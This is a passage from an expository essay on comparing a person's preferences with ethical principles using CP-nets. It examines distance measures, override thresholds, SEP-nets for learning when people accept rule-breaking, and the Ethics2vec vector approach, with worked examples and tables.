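KTD is the largest because the exception also makes the principles rank 511 pairs that the doctor's net leaves unranked. But the doctor can go ahead with any t₁ above 0.004, whichever distance the check uses.

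The distance does describe the two orderings correctly. The principles' net ranks the doctor's favourite second of 1,024 options, below only the same treatment without the painkiller. But a dangerous treatment should be near the bottom. No acyclic CP-net can put it last while keeping the same treatment without the painkiller first, because the other nine decisions would then have to depend on the painkiller, which already depends on them. So part of the problem comes from the language used to write the principles, and a better distance would not remove it.

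A favourite can also break many rules at once. The next table covers ten features and a favourite that breaks the rules for the last few in the shared order. O-CPD is smallest when every feature depends on all the earlier ones and the nets disagree only on the rows that apply to the favourite. The third column covers nets without arrows. The last column gives the favourite's position in the complete ranking that O-CPD uses for the principles.

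| Rules broken | Smallest possible O-CPD | O-CPD without arrows | Favourite's position among 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 512 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 1,024 |

With t₁ = 0.1, a person can pass the check even if their favourite option breaks eight of the ten rules. Tables with hundreds of rows make the problem worse, but the check can miss six broken rules even without any arrows.

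Conversely, the distance can be large even when the person's favourite option is the one the principles recommend. Suppose again that every feature depends on all the earlier ones, but that the nets disagree on every row except the ten that apply to their shared favourite. O-CPD is then 0.33 and the swap-pair distance is 0.80. No two nets with a shared order and the same best option can have a larger O-CPD than this, so a value above one third at least proves that the best options differ.

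This second error is harmless if the search in step 3 starts with the favourite, because it passes immediately. But the lecture notes describe a search for a "less preferred decision". A program that followed this literally would skip the favourite and choose an option that is worse by both standards.

### Checking the choice itself

The average over all pairs measures how often two orderings conflict, but not whether they conflict on the choice at hand. For a single free choice, the simplest remedy is to drop the first check and always run the search, starting with the favourite. As Loreggia and colleagues note, a program can find the best option of an acyclic net in linear time, by setting each feature to its preferred value once its parents are set. To count the broken rules, it then looks up one row per feature in the principles' net. For the doctor, the program reads 20 rows in all,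 which is less work than computing O-CPD.

A top-weighted distance could also be used. The two rankings behind the doctor's O-CPD differ only by a swap of the top two options, so the right weights could make that swap count as much as anyone likes. But someone has to choose the weights, and the methods for these distances need both rankings written out. If all the weight is on first place, the distance only compares the best options, which can be done without the rankings.

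The favourite may also be unavailable. If roadworks close the ring road, the driver's preferences and the principles differ on both remaining features, and O-CPD over the four remaining options is 1, compared with the original 0.86. If roadworks close the school street instead, the preferences and principles match on speed, and O-CPD falls to 0.33. When a restriction fixes a feature's value, as here, restricting the nets only requires deleting the rows that no longer apply. Restrictions that link several features are harder to handle, because finding the best feasible option is then NP-hard.

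A distance between the nets is more useful when nobody knows in advance which options will be available. It gives a rough estimate of how often the two will conflict, and so how often somebody will have to intervene, but not of how serious those conflicts will be.

### How much the person gives up

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports an experiment on whether following the principles makes decisions worse. According to the abstract, the quality of the decision, judged by the person's own preferences, "does not significantly degrade". The abstract gives no figures or thresholds and doesn't define quality. Loreggia and colleagues repeated the claim in 2019, but they didn't use the procedure to make any decisions in that paper's experiment.

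The result depends heavily on the thresholds. With t₁ = 1, the procedure never changes a decision, so decision quality cannot fall, but the principles have no effect. A measure of decision quality therefore means little without a count of the principles that the decisions still break.

How good the compromise looks also depends on how one measures quality. Suppose a person disagrees with the principles on all ten of a set of independent features and is allowed to break five rules. The search satisfies the person's wishes on the first five features and not on the other five. The compromise ranks 32nd of 1,024 options in the complete ordering, within the top 4%, so the loss looks small. Counted by features, however, the person has lost half of what they wanted. The search always puts the concessions as far down the feature order as possible, so a measure based on rank will tend to make the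 compromise look good whatever the principles are.

### One language for preferences and principles

Rossi and Mattei argue for using CP-nets to represent both preferences and ethical principles, because both order the possible decisions by priority. They credit this view of morality to the economist Amartya Sen. If both orderings are in the same language, one can compare them, measure the deviation between them and combine them, and still tell which statements come from the person and which from the principles. *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) adds that keeping the two apart allows different parties to supply them and leaves open how much weight each should get.

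Expressing preferences and principles in the same language makes the second threshold harder to set. The distances assume complete tables, so the principles' net has to rank the values of every feature, even where no ethical principle applies. If the driver could also choose a radio station, the net would have to rank the stations. The threshold t₂ then has to allow for harmless differences of this kind as well as real breaches, without distinguishing between them. One solution is to copy the person's own preferences into the principles' net wherever no principle applies. A limit of zero broken rules would then mean that the driver obeys every principle and is free in everything else, which is close to what "override" ought to mean.

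Rossi and Mattei acknowledge that CP-nets have limited expressive power, and ask whether more expressive logics could replace them. They leave open who should choose the principles, how a system used in many countries should handle moral differences between cultures, and how it should adapt as moral views change. They are also unsure when a system made of several well-behaved components will behave well.

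Their other example is a film recommender that uses no rules. It learns one policy from a parent's examples of which films a child may watch, and another from ratings that show which films the child enjoys. The designer sets a parameter that moves the system smoothly from following only the constraints to following only the ratings. This trade-off applies directly to each recommendation, so the system does not need a distance between two orderings.

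Rossi and Mattei expect that many systems will need a mixture, such as written rules for the principles and a learned model for the preferences, and they ask how to measure the deviation between the two. Sampling random pairs of options partly answers this, because each model only has to compare two options at a time. However, the result is again an average, and it would almost certainly miss the case of the doctor's painkiller.

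### Learning when people accept breaking a rule

Some of the same researchers later studied when a principle should give way. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Read literally, the sign keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but lets in drones. People easily see the exceptions, whereas a fixed constraint on an AI system may be too strict in one case and too lenient in the next.

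Awad and colleagues think that people usually apply a rule quickly and without much thought, but can reason more slowly about whether to override it. In doing so they may weigh the consequences, or ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. To represent this, the researchers extend CP-nets to *SEP-nets* (Scenario-Evaluation-Preference networks), which have three kinds of variable:

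- *Scenario variables* describe the situation, for example where a queue is and why somebody wants to jump it.
- *Evaluation variables* hold judgements about the situation, such as how much the people waiting would lose.
- *Preference variables* describe the decision, here whether to let the person in.

To use the network, one fixes the scenario, computes the evaluations and then reads off the preferred decision. Two outcomes are comparable only if they have the same scenario and the same evaluations. This would help with the doctor's case, where the conflict was one pair among half a million. If the other nine treatments are already settled, they belong to the scenario, and the only comparison left is between giving the painkiller and withholding it.

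The study asked participants about 25 scenarios involving queues at a deli, a single bathroom and an airport security check. The scenarios varied the delay to the queue, the benefit to the person jumping it, the benefit to those waiting, and how likely such a situation was to arise. The task was to predict whether a participant would let the person jump the queue. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in a short paper of the same name.

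| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with tables | 78.7% | 0.733 | 22 ms |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% | 0.722 | 259 ms |
| XGBoost | 78.7% | 0.731 | 109 ms |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 0.712 | 303 ms |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 0.649 | 6,157 ms |

The best version of the SEP-net is only as accurate as XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, although the 2024 paper presents the SEP-net as more accurate than its competitors. The SEP-net's main advantages are that it trains faster and that people can read its reasoning from the tables. The published precision and recall imply that always predicting the more common answer would have been right about 58% of the time. All the models do clearly better than that, but each still gets at least one answer in five wrong.

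Awad and colleagues don't use a distance between orderings and mention the earlier distances only as related work, but their accuracy score measures much the same thing. Each scenario has two options, and a prediction is correct when the model and the participant rank them the same way. An accuracy of 78.7% therefore corresponds to a normalised Kendall tau distance of 0.213, averaged over the answers. The earlier objection applies here too, since a model could score well and still be wrong in the one scenario where a mistake does real harm.

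### Comparing decision strategies as vectors

Ethical criteria often have no common unit, as when a medical system has to weigh a patient's life against the cost of treatment. To address this, *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) proposes representing an automatic agent's way of deciding as a vector and comparing agents with human values through these vectors. The comparison uses a metric, but not one between preference orderings.

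The method assumes that the agent's strategy is the best one for some objective. If people accept that strategy, it must also be the best one for some weighted sum of their own criteria, which restricts the possible weights. Suppose a system gives a $50,000 treatment whenever it has at least a 1% chance of saving the patient's life. A hospital that accepts this rule as the right trade-off implicitly values a life at $5 million, because 1% of that equals the treatment's cost. A 2% threshold would imply $2.5 million. Bontempi first works out the method for yes-or-no decisions like this one, then extends it to continuous control, as in a self-driving car.

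Weights record how much worse one breach is than another, which a CP-net leaves out. As with reward functions, a distance between lists of weights has to ignore their scale. Inferring a hospital's values from its acceptance of a system is a weaker step. The hospital may accept the system because nobody has told it where the threshold lies, or because the alternatives are worse, and the weights recovered from its decisions then don't reflect its own values.
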